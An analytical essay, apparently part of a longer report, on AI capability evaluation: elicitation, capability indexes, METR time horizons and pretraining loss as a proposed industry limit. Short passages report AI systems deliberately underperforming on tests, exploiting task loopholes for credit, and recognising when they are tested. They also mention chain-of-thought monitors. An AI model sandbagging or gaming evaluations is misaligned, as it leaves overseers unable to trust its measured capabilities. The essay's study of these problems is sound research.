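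Barnett and Thiergart's *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives an example from CyberSecEval 2, a security benchmark. Its tests included buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write more data into a program's memory than the program has set aside for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of these flaws in the original evaluation. Google's security team Project Zero then gave the same model a better scaffold in a research project called Project Naptime. The model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

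Most of the gain came from the scaffold, since the score had already reached 71% before the extra attempts. A regulator who had taken the first result as the model's limit would have underestimated its ability on this test by a factor of 20. But this is an extreme case, which Barnett and Thiergart chose because the jump was so large. It also covers only one model and one class of flaws, so it doesn't show how much tests usually underestimate models.

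Even a success supports only limited conclusions. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of security questions will probably do about as well on similar questions. It could do better or worse in real conditions, because real attacks aren't drawn from a standard set.

### How much elicitation adds in 2026

Newer measurements show gains that range from almost nothing to very large. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 leading models on seven benchmarks. They varied how much computing the models could use while working, measured in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. They also let the models summarise earlier work when it grew too long and submit an answer up to 999 times. In one of two conditions, the models learned whether each answer was right.

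The table gives the average gains on the five benchmarks in the main experiment. Gains are in percentage points, except for HealthBench's gain from a larger budget, which is in points on its own scale. The budget column compares the usual published limit with the limit in the study. The last column compares a model's first submission with its best submission. The two kinds of gain overlap, so they can't be added.

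| Benchmark | Type of task | Token budget | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a computer's command line | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
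| HealthBench (hard questions) | Medical conversations | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

Some of these numbers are uncertain. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so one extra solution adds more than 8 points, and McFadyen and colleagues give the gain as 11.7 ± 11.0. The gains on the two programming benchmarks were small partly because the limits were already generous. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. Elicitation therefore adds more when the earlier evaluation was weaker.

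The gains from repeated submissions can also be misleading, because a model got credit if any of its answers was right, even if it later replaced that answer with a worse one. Models made such replacements most often on HealthBench. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 when they didn't. These gains are therefore most relevant to people who can check the results, as someone attacking a computer system often can.

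The token budget has the largest effect in cyberattack tests. AISI estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed 80% of the time on security tasks that take a skilled human roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rose to about 14 hours. No model completed the institute's 20-hour simulated attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the hardest ones first.

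AISI also found that newer models make better use of a large budget than older ones, so a limit that was adequate for last year's model may hide more of what this year's model can do. Each doubling of the budget adds only about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain requires a larger budget increase than the last.

McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods, with no benchmark-specific scaffold and no extra training, so their gains are a lower bound on what elicitation can add.

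### When a failure is good evidence

A model's failure on a test can still be some evidence, and developers rely on such failures whenever they argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart think this argument can work in principle for misuse by people if two conditions hold.

For failure on a proxy task to rule out a dangerous capability, anyone who can do the dangerous task must also be able to do the proxy. If building a working weapon requires a certain laboratory skill, a model that can't supply the skill can't guide a novice through the whole project. It helps if the proxy is much easier than the real task, because that leaves some room for error. But the argument fails if an attacker can get around the proxy, for example by hiring someone with the skill or combining two models that each lack part of what is needed.

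The other condition is that the evaluators are better at drawing out the ability than anyone likely to misuse the model. They can have advantages such as a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, permission to train it further, and more computing power, while ordinary users may have only monitored access to the finished product.

A simple calculation shows how much the quality of elicitation matters. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model can do the proxy task. If it can, their tests will reveal this 90% of the time, and if it can't, it will always fail. After a failure, the chance that the model has the ability is

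(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%

If the dangerous task requires the proxy, the chance that the model can do the dangerous task is no higher than that figure. But if the tests would reveal the ability only half the time, the figure rises to about 11%. The weak point is the assumed 90% chance that the tests would reveal the ability, because evaluators have no principled way to tell how close they have come to a model's best performance.

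Repeating a failed test a few times doesn't solve this. A model that fails five times out of five could still have a true success rate as high as 45% with the same scaffold, at the usual 95% confidence level. Evaluators learn more by increasing the budget and checking whether the results keep improving. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", beyond which a larger budget no longer lets a model complete harder tasks. Results that stop improving as the budget grows are better evidence of a limit than a single low score, but a different scaffold could make them improve again.

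The evaluators' advantage can also disappear after the test. If the developer publishes the model's weights, or someone steals them, attackers can retrain the model too. Elicitation methods also improve, often quickly after a release, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers may treat a result as valid for only a limited time. A government with large resources might elicit more from the model than the evaluators from the start. Barnett and Thiergart note that such an attacker may have little reason to try if it can already achieve its goal without AI, but this changes once a model offers new abilities or large savings.

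They are much more pessimistic about systems that might cause harm on their own initiative. Evaluators would have to find everything such a system could do, including methods no human has thought of, rather than just outdo human attackers. A system might also deliberately underperform on a test, which would make its failures less informative, though its successes would be just as convincing.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that current evaluation methods can't establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities. That is right if an upper bound has to be a guarantee. But many safety decisions rest on probabilities, and failing a well-designed test can considerably lower the probability that a model is dangerous. Their proposal doesn't depend on how an upper bound is defined. They want regulators to make developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, and to stop development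 if the justifications are inadequate.

### Tests that models still fail

An argument from failure needs a test that the model fails, and such tests are becoming scarce. If a model passes every task, evaluators learn only that its limit is above the level tested. In 2026, this led to the argument that evaluators would soon have no practical test hard enough to find a model's limit.

Several test suites have already come close to this point. In May 2026, AISI reported that some of the latest models had reached the limit of what its collection of short cyber tasks could measure. AISI could still estimate how long a task these models could handle, but only because it capped them at 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, they succeeded too often for AISI to calculate an estimate. AISI knows that the cap understates what the models can do, but keeps it so that it can compare models.

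METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. METR had since increased the number of longer tasks from 14 to 31. With the new suite, the upper end of its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was still 2.3 times the central figure, down from 4.4 times with the old one. ARC-AGI-3 lost much of its difficulty within months of its release. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, and GPT-6 Astra later reached 62.7% using only the standard scaffold.

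Evaluators can write harder tests, but the cost grows with the length of the tasks. Timing three specialists on each of 40 tasks that last 40 hours would take 4,800 hours of skilled work, in addition to the work of writing the tasks. The models may improve faster than evaluators can finish the test. It is still possible to show a ceiling, and AISI's simulated networks are much harder than its short tasks, but these problems shorten the time a developer can rely on any particular test.

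One response is to leave a safety margin, so that stronger safeguards apply before a model reaches the dangerous level. The Frontier Model Forum recommends leaving this "buffer room" for later improvements in elicitation. It is hard to decide how large the margin should be. A larger budget added 0.3 points on one benchmark but multiplied the length of cyber tasks that models could manage by about seven, so a margin suited to the first would be far too small for the second.

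Evaluators can also test the model both before and after the developer adds safeguards, as Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) propose in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. The earlier test estimates what someone could do after getting past the safeguards, and the later one checks whether the safeguards work. If a model has a dangerous ability but reliably refuses to use it, the developer might offer the model through a monitored service but shouldn't publish its weights. If a model has no dangerous ability and refuses nothing, it may be safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next model. Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely tested both versions and that outside evaluators mostly saw only the version with safeguards. Neither test gives an upper bound on what users could do, since they may find better ways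 to elicit the ability or defeat the safeguards.

Evaluators can also give the model extra training in the ability they are worried about. This can reveal skills that prompts alone would miss, and it imitates what a determined attacker could do with the weights. It works best where people can supply good examples, such as known software flaws, but it can't teach a model an attack that nobody has discovered.

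Each of these measures either makes a model's failure on a test more reliable evidence or leaves more room for error, so none of them helps once the model passes. A developer that still wants to argue that the risk is low then needs a harder test, a trial with human participants, or evidence that its safeguards will work.

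## Putting many tests on one scale

As tests become too easy, evaluators replace them with harder ones. Models from 2023 and 2026 may therefore have no informative test in common, because the newer model passes nearly all the old tests and the older model fails nearly all the new ones.

Researchers have tried two ways around this. Some use scores from many benchmarks to estimate both how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is. This gives a capability index, one number for each model's general capability. Others measure how long tasks take a skilled person and then find each model's time horizon, the length of task it succeeds at half the time.

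### Inferring ability from a table of scores

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method used in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. Three of the paper's five authors worked at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which paid for the study.

They give each model one number, its capability C. They give each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

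score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is the S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores climb as capability rises. It is steep when a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, and shallow when they range from easy to very hard. The method resembles the item response theory that Jo and Wilson used, with a whole benchmark in place of each question.

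Ho and colleagues put OpenAI's GPT-4o at 1.77 and its later model GPT-5 at 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 2.3 and slope 4, GPT-4o should score σ(4 × (1.77 − 2.3)) = σ(−2.12), or about 11%, and GPT-5 should score σ(4 × (2.65 − 2.3)) = σ(1.4), or about 80%. With the same slope but a difficulty of 0, both models would score above 99.9%, and with a difficulty of 5, both would score close to 0%. The gap in capability is the same in all three cases, but the scores show it clearly only when the benchmark's difficulty is near the models' level.

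To estimate the numbers, Ho and colleagues gathered 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI produced some of the scores itself under consistent conditions and took the rest from other sources, which often used different scaffolds for different models. A full table would hold 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths are missing. The gaps don't matter much as long as the benchmarks have enough models in common. If GPT-4o took one benchmark alongside an older model and another alongside a newer one, its scores link the older model to the newer one. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, because so few scores add little information to the fit.

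A program does the fitting by ordinary least squares. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, and compares the scores these numbers imply with the real ones. It then adjusts all the numbers together to minimize the squared errors plus a small penalty on extreme values. This usually takes a few seconds.

The scores don't determine where the scale starts or how big its unit is. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change C − D, so the expected scores stay the same. They also stay the same if every capability and difficulty is doubled and every slope is halved. For example, GPT-4o's capability would become 3.54, and it would still score 11% on a benchmark whose new difficulty is 4.6 and new slope is 2. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the difficulty of one benchmark, the commonsense reasoning test WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1. The public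 Epoch index uses a different zero and unit, so its numbers aren't directly comparable with these.

We therefore can't say that GPT-5 is "50% more capable" than GPT-4o, because moving the scale's zero point would change that ratio. Comparing gaps between scores is safer. GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4, and the smaller model o1-mini is 0.56 units above GPT-4, so o1-mini is about halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5 whatever the unit.

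The curve is a simplification. A model that guesses on four-option questions scores about 25%, not zero, and errors in an answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. Ho and colleagues also think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Nearly every model scores close to zero on these, where the curve is flat, so a hard benchmark looks almost the same in the data as an extremely hard one.

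### Measuring difficulty in human working time

The index derives difficulty entirely from AI models' scores, while METR derives it from human performance. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because they thought the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation estimates the time people need for each task. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If three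 people take one, two and four hours, the task counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the time staff took when checking the task.

The model then tries each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it got the credit by exploiting a loophole rather than by doing the work, and correct the scores. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

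P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. Ho and colleagues use the same curve, with log h as the model's capability and log t as the task's difficulty.

GPT-5's time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes refers to how long tasks take people, not, as is often assumed, how long GPT-5 can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. GPT-5's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so it doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

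The comparison is also with someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, rather than an employee who has known the code for years. Unlike most jobs, the tasks are self-contained and a program can mark them. METR found that horizons in other fields grew similarly but differed greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

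The human times are a weak point. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis without treating the human times as exact. The horizons' doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%. So METR's chart is much better evidence of how fast horizons are growing than of how long any one horizon is. Even the growth rate could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which outsiders can't check without more data.

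### Converting one scale into the other

Ho and colleagues compared their index with METR's horizons for models that had both. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models, and tested it on the rest. The two matched well, with an R² of 0.85. (R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that another accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect match.) The conversion is

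time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

which gives about 7 minutes for GPT-4o and 3 hours for GPT-5. The table applies it to several OpenAI models, using the capabilities that Ho and colleagues estimated, and adds the score each model should get on the invented benchmark with difficulty 2.3 and slope 4.

| Model | Capability | Expected score on the invented benchmark | Converted time horizon |
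|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 6% | 4 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 11% | 7 minutes |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 30% | 23 minutes |
| o1 (high effort) | 2.28 | 48% | 46 minutes |
| o3 (high effort) | 2.51 | 70% | 1 hour 48 minutes |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 2.65 | 80% | 3 hours |

METR's own figure for GPT-5 is about a quarter lower than the converted one. Errors of this size are easy to make because each unit of capability multiplies the horizon by 40, so a mistake of 0.1 units changes it by about 45%.

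The index predicts horizons better than most single benchmarks do. For the 18 benchmarks with enough data to compare, the median R² was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified, a software-engineering test that one might expect to match METR's software tasks closely, had a negative R², so guessing the average horizon for every model would have worked better. Some of the agreement between the index and the horizons is unsurprising, though, because both rise with a model's release date, and two quantities that grow steadily over the same years will correlate even if they measure different abilities.

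### The November 2026 results

By early 2026, METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure the strongest models precisely. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

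On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). The paper reports that the time horizons of the leading models were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would become roughly ten times longer in a year.

*ИИ уже обгоняет программистов. Но есть одна проблема, которую не решить кодом* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian security site SecurityLab, describes METR's tests. METR kept 222 of its earlier tasks and added 36 harder ones in 12 categories. It also ran 75 separate tasks in which models had to reproduce existing programs. The models tested included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

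For 31 of the 36 new tasks, specialists estimated how long a person would need to reach a given result instead of timing a full attempt. Timing people would have cost too much because some of the tasks would take hundreds of hours or rare expertise. A time horizon is attractive because it compares a model with measured human performance, but the longest horizons are now based mostly on experts' estimates.

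On programming and optimisation tasks, METR also often failed to find experts who could beat the best models. Once models have reached or passed expert performance, adding more human results does little to show how far above it they are.

The other difficulty is that there is no automatic way to mark many of the abilities that matter for research. METR asked models to design new evaluations, which its researchers then scored. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, although they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Antipov adds that the models kept proposing familiar, automatically marked tests even when METR had asked for something else.

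In another exercise, models graded critiques of philosophical arguments. The best of them outperformed METR's estimate for experts who had five minutes per critique, but no public model matched the estimate for experts with 15 minutes. Using AI models to grade such work could save METR much expert time, but the models were reliable only when they graded weaker models. On a scale from 0 to 1, Opus 5.5 marked some of GPT-6 Astra's work about 0.2 points higher than a human expert did.

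These tests don't yet give a growth rate for judgement like the one for programming. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects such trends to remain hard to establish. The tests don't show a fixed limit either, since the evaluation designs improved within a year.

Results from inside AI companies suggest how much difference the type of task makes. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons that others inferred from index scores with those that OpenAI and Google report for their own work. It uses a stricter standard, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

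Naam treats this as evidence that the famous charts are wrong, but they may be right about tidy tasks. METR has always said that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. The charts may still mislead anyone who uses them to estimate how much of a researcher's job a model can do. With a gap of 30 or 40 times, an index score converted into hours is a poor basis for that estimate.

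### Whether equal steps are equal progress

Claims such as "this model was a bigger leap than the last one" or "progress has doubled in speed" require a scale on which one unit always stands for the same amount of improvement, not just a correct ranking. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no such scale. A degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on a thermometer, but every available measure of AI is only related to capability, and one unit may stand for more improvement in some parts of the range than in others.

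The capability index's equal steps come from its formula. Ho and colleagues chose a curve where, on any one benchmark, each extra unit of C multiplies the odds of success by the same amount. Another curve could stretch the top of the scale and still put the models in the same order, and scores alone can't show which version has steps of equal real importance. The index's arbitrary zero and unit are not the problem here, since Celsius has those too.

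Time horizons have natural units, but the same difficulty arises. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that task difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o's converted horizon of 7 minutes falls in this range, where a small gain in ability can add many minutes.

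This affects the important question of whether AI is speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company's internal data. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises the assessment's main finding: capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The published part of METR's argument is based mainly on a capability index.

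If a unit on that index has become easier to gain, some of the apparent acceleration comes from the scale. METR also saw other evidence, including internal measurements and interviews with staff, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little beyond the index.

Ho and colleagues had already tested how well an index can reveal a change in the pace of progress. In simulated data, their method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. It also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations, on average, when there was none. On the real scores, it dated a change to April 2024, when progress among the best models rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. They recommend treating such a signal as a reason to investigate, which seems right given the false alarms. METR's assessment used more evidence than this method does, so the 38%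 doesn't apply to it.

### One ability or several

Describing a model by a single number assumes that its abilities rise and fall together. Ho and colleagues say this isn't strictly true, but they kept the assumption to see whether the simplest method would work. How much the assumption distorts the result depends on how closely the abilities are linked, which researchers can study with factor analysis.

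Psychologists developed this technique to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In its simplest form, it treats each standardised score z as

z = λF + u

where F is a hidden ability, or factor, that all the tests share, λ is the test's "loading", which shows how strongly the score depends on F, and u is everything particular to that test. If two tests both have loadings of 0.9, their scores should have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. When one factor can't reproduce the observed correlations, the analyst adds more.

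*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applied the technique to a leaderboard run by the firm Artificial Analysis, which tests every model under the same set-up. The data, a snapshot from July 2026, covers 421 model configurations and 12 benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort, so the same model can appear several times. Eight of the benchmarks cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, finding information in long texts and following instructions. The other four, which Zhu calls economic benchmarks, imitate paid professional work or jobs that need many steps with tools. The main results come from the only 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks.

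Zhu fixed four hypotheses and their pass marks before the analysis, and reported the two that failed. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, which is the variation the benchmarks share. A standard check that compares the data with random numbers supported keeping only one factor. The economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own.

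A dominant factor need not be a general ability, however. Among children aged 4 to 14, height and vocabulary correlate strongly because both increase with age. Release date could similarly produce a dominant factor among AI models, since newer models tend to be better at almost everything. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half the variation in the first factor (R² = 0.505).

Zhu then removed the part of every score that release date could predict, and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points, to 59.6%, just short of the 15-point drop Zhu had set as the pass mark. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5.3-point rise to a 32.7-point fall. When Zhu kept only one row per underlying model, the drop was 24.1 points. Even a large drop wouldn't show that the general factor is an illusion, because newer models are more capable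 and the adjustment removes some of that progress too.

Zhu also tested prediction directly by hiding one economic benchmark at a time and estimating its scores from the other eleven. The average of the other scores accounted for 77.1% of the variation in the hidden ones, and three factors accounted for 80.8%. Using three factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 on the standardised scale, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055, so the gain is small but probably not due to chance. Two, four or five factors also beat the average, and using several factors gave better predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks.

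The gain depends on the statistical method. Using several factors gave better predictions with linear methods, which were the most accurate overall, but worse predictions with methods built from decision trees. Zhu also kept the other three economic benchmarks in the data when predicting the fourth, and did not run the harder test of hiding all four at once.

Several factors predict better than one, even though the data support only one, because a pattern too weak to pass the check for extra factors can still improve predictions slightly. The check is strict. With 96 configurations, a second factor needed a strength of 1.57 to stand out from random data, and it reached 0.91. Zhu concludes that one number captures most of what distinguishes the models on this leaderboard, and that the separate scores are still worth publishing. The single number is less informative for someone choosing between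 models released in the same month, because much of its power comes from separating old models from new ones.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible result with a different population of models. *AI Cartography* compared six possible structures for the answers of more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. A structure with one general ability plus a separate ability for each benchmark best predicted held-out answers. Its average error was 0.21, against 0.23 for a general ability alone, so the extra structure again gave a real but modest improvement. Many models on that leaderboard are altered copies of a few originals, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests. The study also found that larger models can do better on one benchmark and worse on another.

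### What the single number hides

An average gain of a few percentage points can hide large errors for particular models. Ho and colleagues looked for these errors in the residuals, the differences between models' actual scores and the scores predicted from their index numbers. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower.

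Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic was concentrating on code and Google DeepMind on images and other media. They also cite an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second dimension behind the scores. Its author called it "Claudiness", meaning strong coding but poor vision and mathematics.

Such a profile can matter a lot. Suppose two models both have a capability of 2.3, but one is equally good at everything, while the other has an effective capability of 2.6 on code and 2.0 on images. On a coding benchmark and an image benchmark, each with difficulty 2.3 and slope 4, the even model scores 50% on both. The specialist scores 77% on the coding benchmark and 23% on the image benchmark. Someone looking only at their equal index numbers couldn't tell which model could do more damage in a cyberattack.

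The index also leaves out speed and price, which affect how widely people can use a model. Faults in its benchmarks carry over to it, and the 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Because the method weights whole benchmarks rather than individual questions, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without adding information.

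An assessor who cares about one kind of danger could apply the same method to a chosen set of benchmarks, such as tests of cyber skills. Ho and colleagues suggest narrower indexes like this, but each index needs many models with scores on several of the same tests. Public benchmarks in mathematics and coding often have such scores. They are much harder to get for dangerous abilities when companies build their own tests and run them mainly on their own models.

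## Pretraining loss as a common measure and as a proposed limit

Capability indexes and time horizons only keep working if people keep writing harder tests. Pretraining loss avoids this problem. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text at the end of the first stage of training, before developers teach it to reason at length or act as an assistant. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which disclosed the company's own loss figures and proposed that rival developers use such figures to agree on limits. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan also published Anthropic's figures, but thinks loss has serious drawbacks as a limit.

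### Scoring a model's predictions

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The cat sat on the", a good model gives "mat" a fairly high probability and "of" a very low one. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

To measure the result, developers run the model on text they kept out of training and record the probability *p* it gave to each correct token. The cross-entropy loss over *N* tokens is

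loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Log-perplexity is therefore another name for the loss.

Suppose a test text has three tokens, and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, so the loss is their average, 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. A perplexity of 4 means the average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

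Nobody has to write questions to measure pretraining loss, because the model predicts each token of a text and the text contains the answer. A million tokens provide a million questions that a program can mark. Developers also don't need to choose which danger to test for, build a scaffold, or pay experts for a human comparison.

Measuring pretraining loss requires choosing the text to measure it on. OpenAI uses source code from its internal codebase. Private code is less likely than a public benchmark to have leaked into the training data, but a model's loss on code may be a poor guide to how well it predicts medical or legal writing.

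### Pachocki's case for common limits

Pachocki's argument starts from the link between prediction and compression. A program can store a text in less space by giving short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. A token with a probability of one half needs about one bit, and one with a probability of one eighth needs about three, so a model that predicts the text better can compress it further. To predict well, a model has to learn the regularities behind the text, which in a mathematical proof include some mathematics. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes the same idea as central to the GPT-4.5 team's work, and adds that small improvements in loss can bring disproportionately large changes in what a model does.

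Pachocki thinks that most other training methods harness intelligence that comes from pretraining, and that surprising new abilities appear mainly when compression improves. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists OpenAI's approximate figures alongside the abilities Pachocki associates with them. The perplexities in the table assume natural logarithms, the usual convention.

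| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Usable step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | under 0.80 | under 2.2 | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Breakthroughs on open mathematical problems |

According to Pachocki, soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a pretraining loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-standing mathematical problems began appearing one after another in one company chat thread. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027. He expects more transformative abilities at losses between about 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

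The table is limited evidence because it comes from one company and Pachocki matched abilities to loss values after the abilities had appeared. Other training methods were improving over the same years, so the order of events doesn't show how much of each advance came from better compression.

Still, if Pachocki is right, developers could meet dangerous abilities that nobody has thought to test for. He also expects the main alignment checks to become less reliable, and models to get better at recognising when they are being tested. His proposed "common limits" would be based on perplexity "and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Once they reached it, the industry would set another limit and milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought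 monitors, which look for signs of misconduct in the reasoning a model writes out.

Pachocki's proposal has the same "if-then" form as the commitments that Karnofsky described, but its trigger is a general measure instead of a particular dangerous ability. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

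### The fall in OpenAI's loss since early 2026

OpenAI's figures cover 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to them. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased internal model.

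Moving from 0.76 to 0.70, the top of Pachocki's window, would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

The factor of seven is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from about four to ten, depending on how METR fits the trend. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI admits that its test dataset is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. The post describes Ord's explanation as possible but unlikely.

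Even if the break is real, research may not have become seven times faster. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. The break coincides with a model known as Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied its backlog of improvements, and then made quick gains with computing power it already had. gw doesn't claim to know this is true, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

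If so, the average over the whole period may be a better guide than either line. That average is a fall of about 0.05 a year, from 0.99 in 2022 to 0.76 in late 2026, or roughly a third of the recent rate.

Anthropic's figures give this explanation some support. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat, so Anthropic had less catching up to do.

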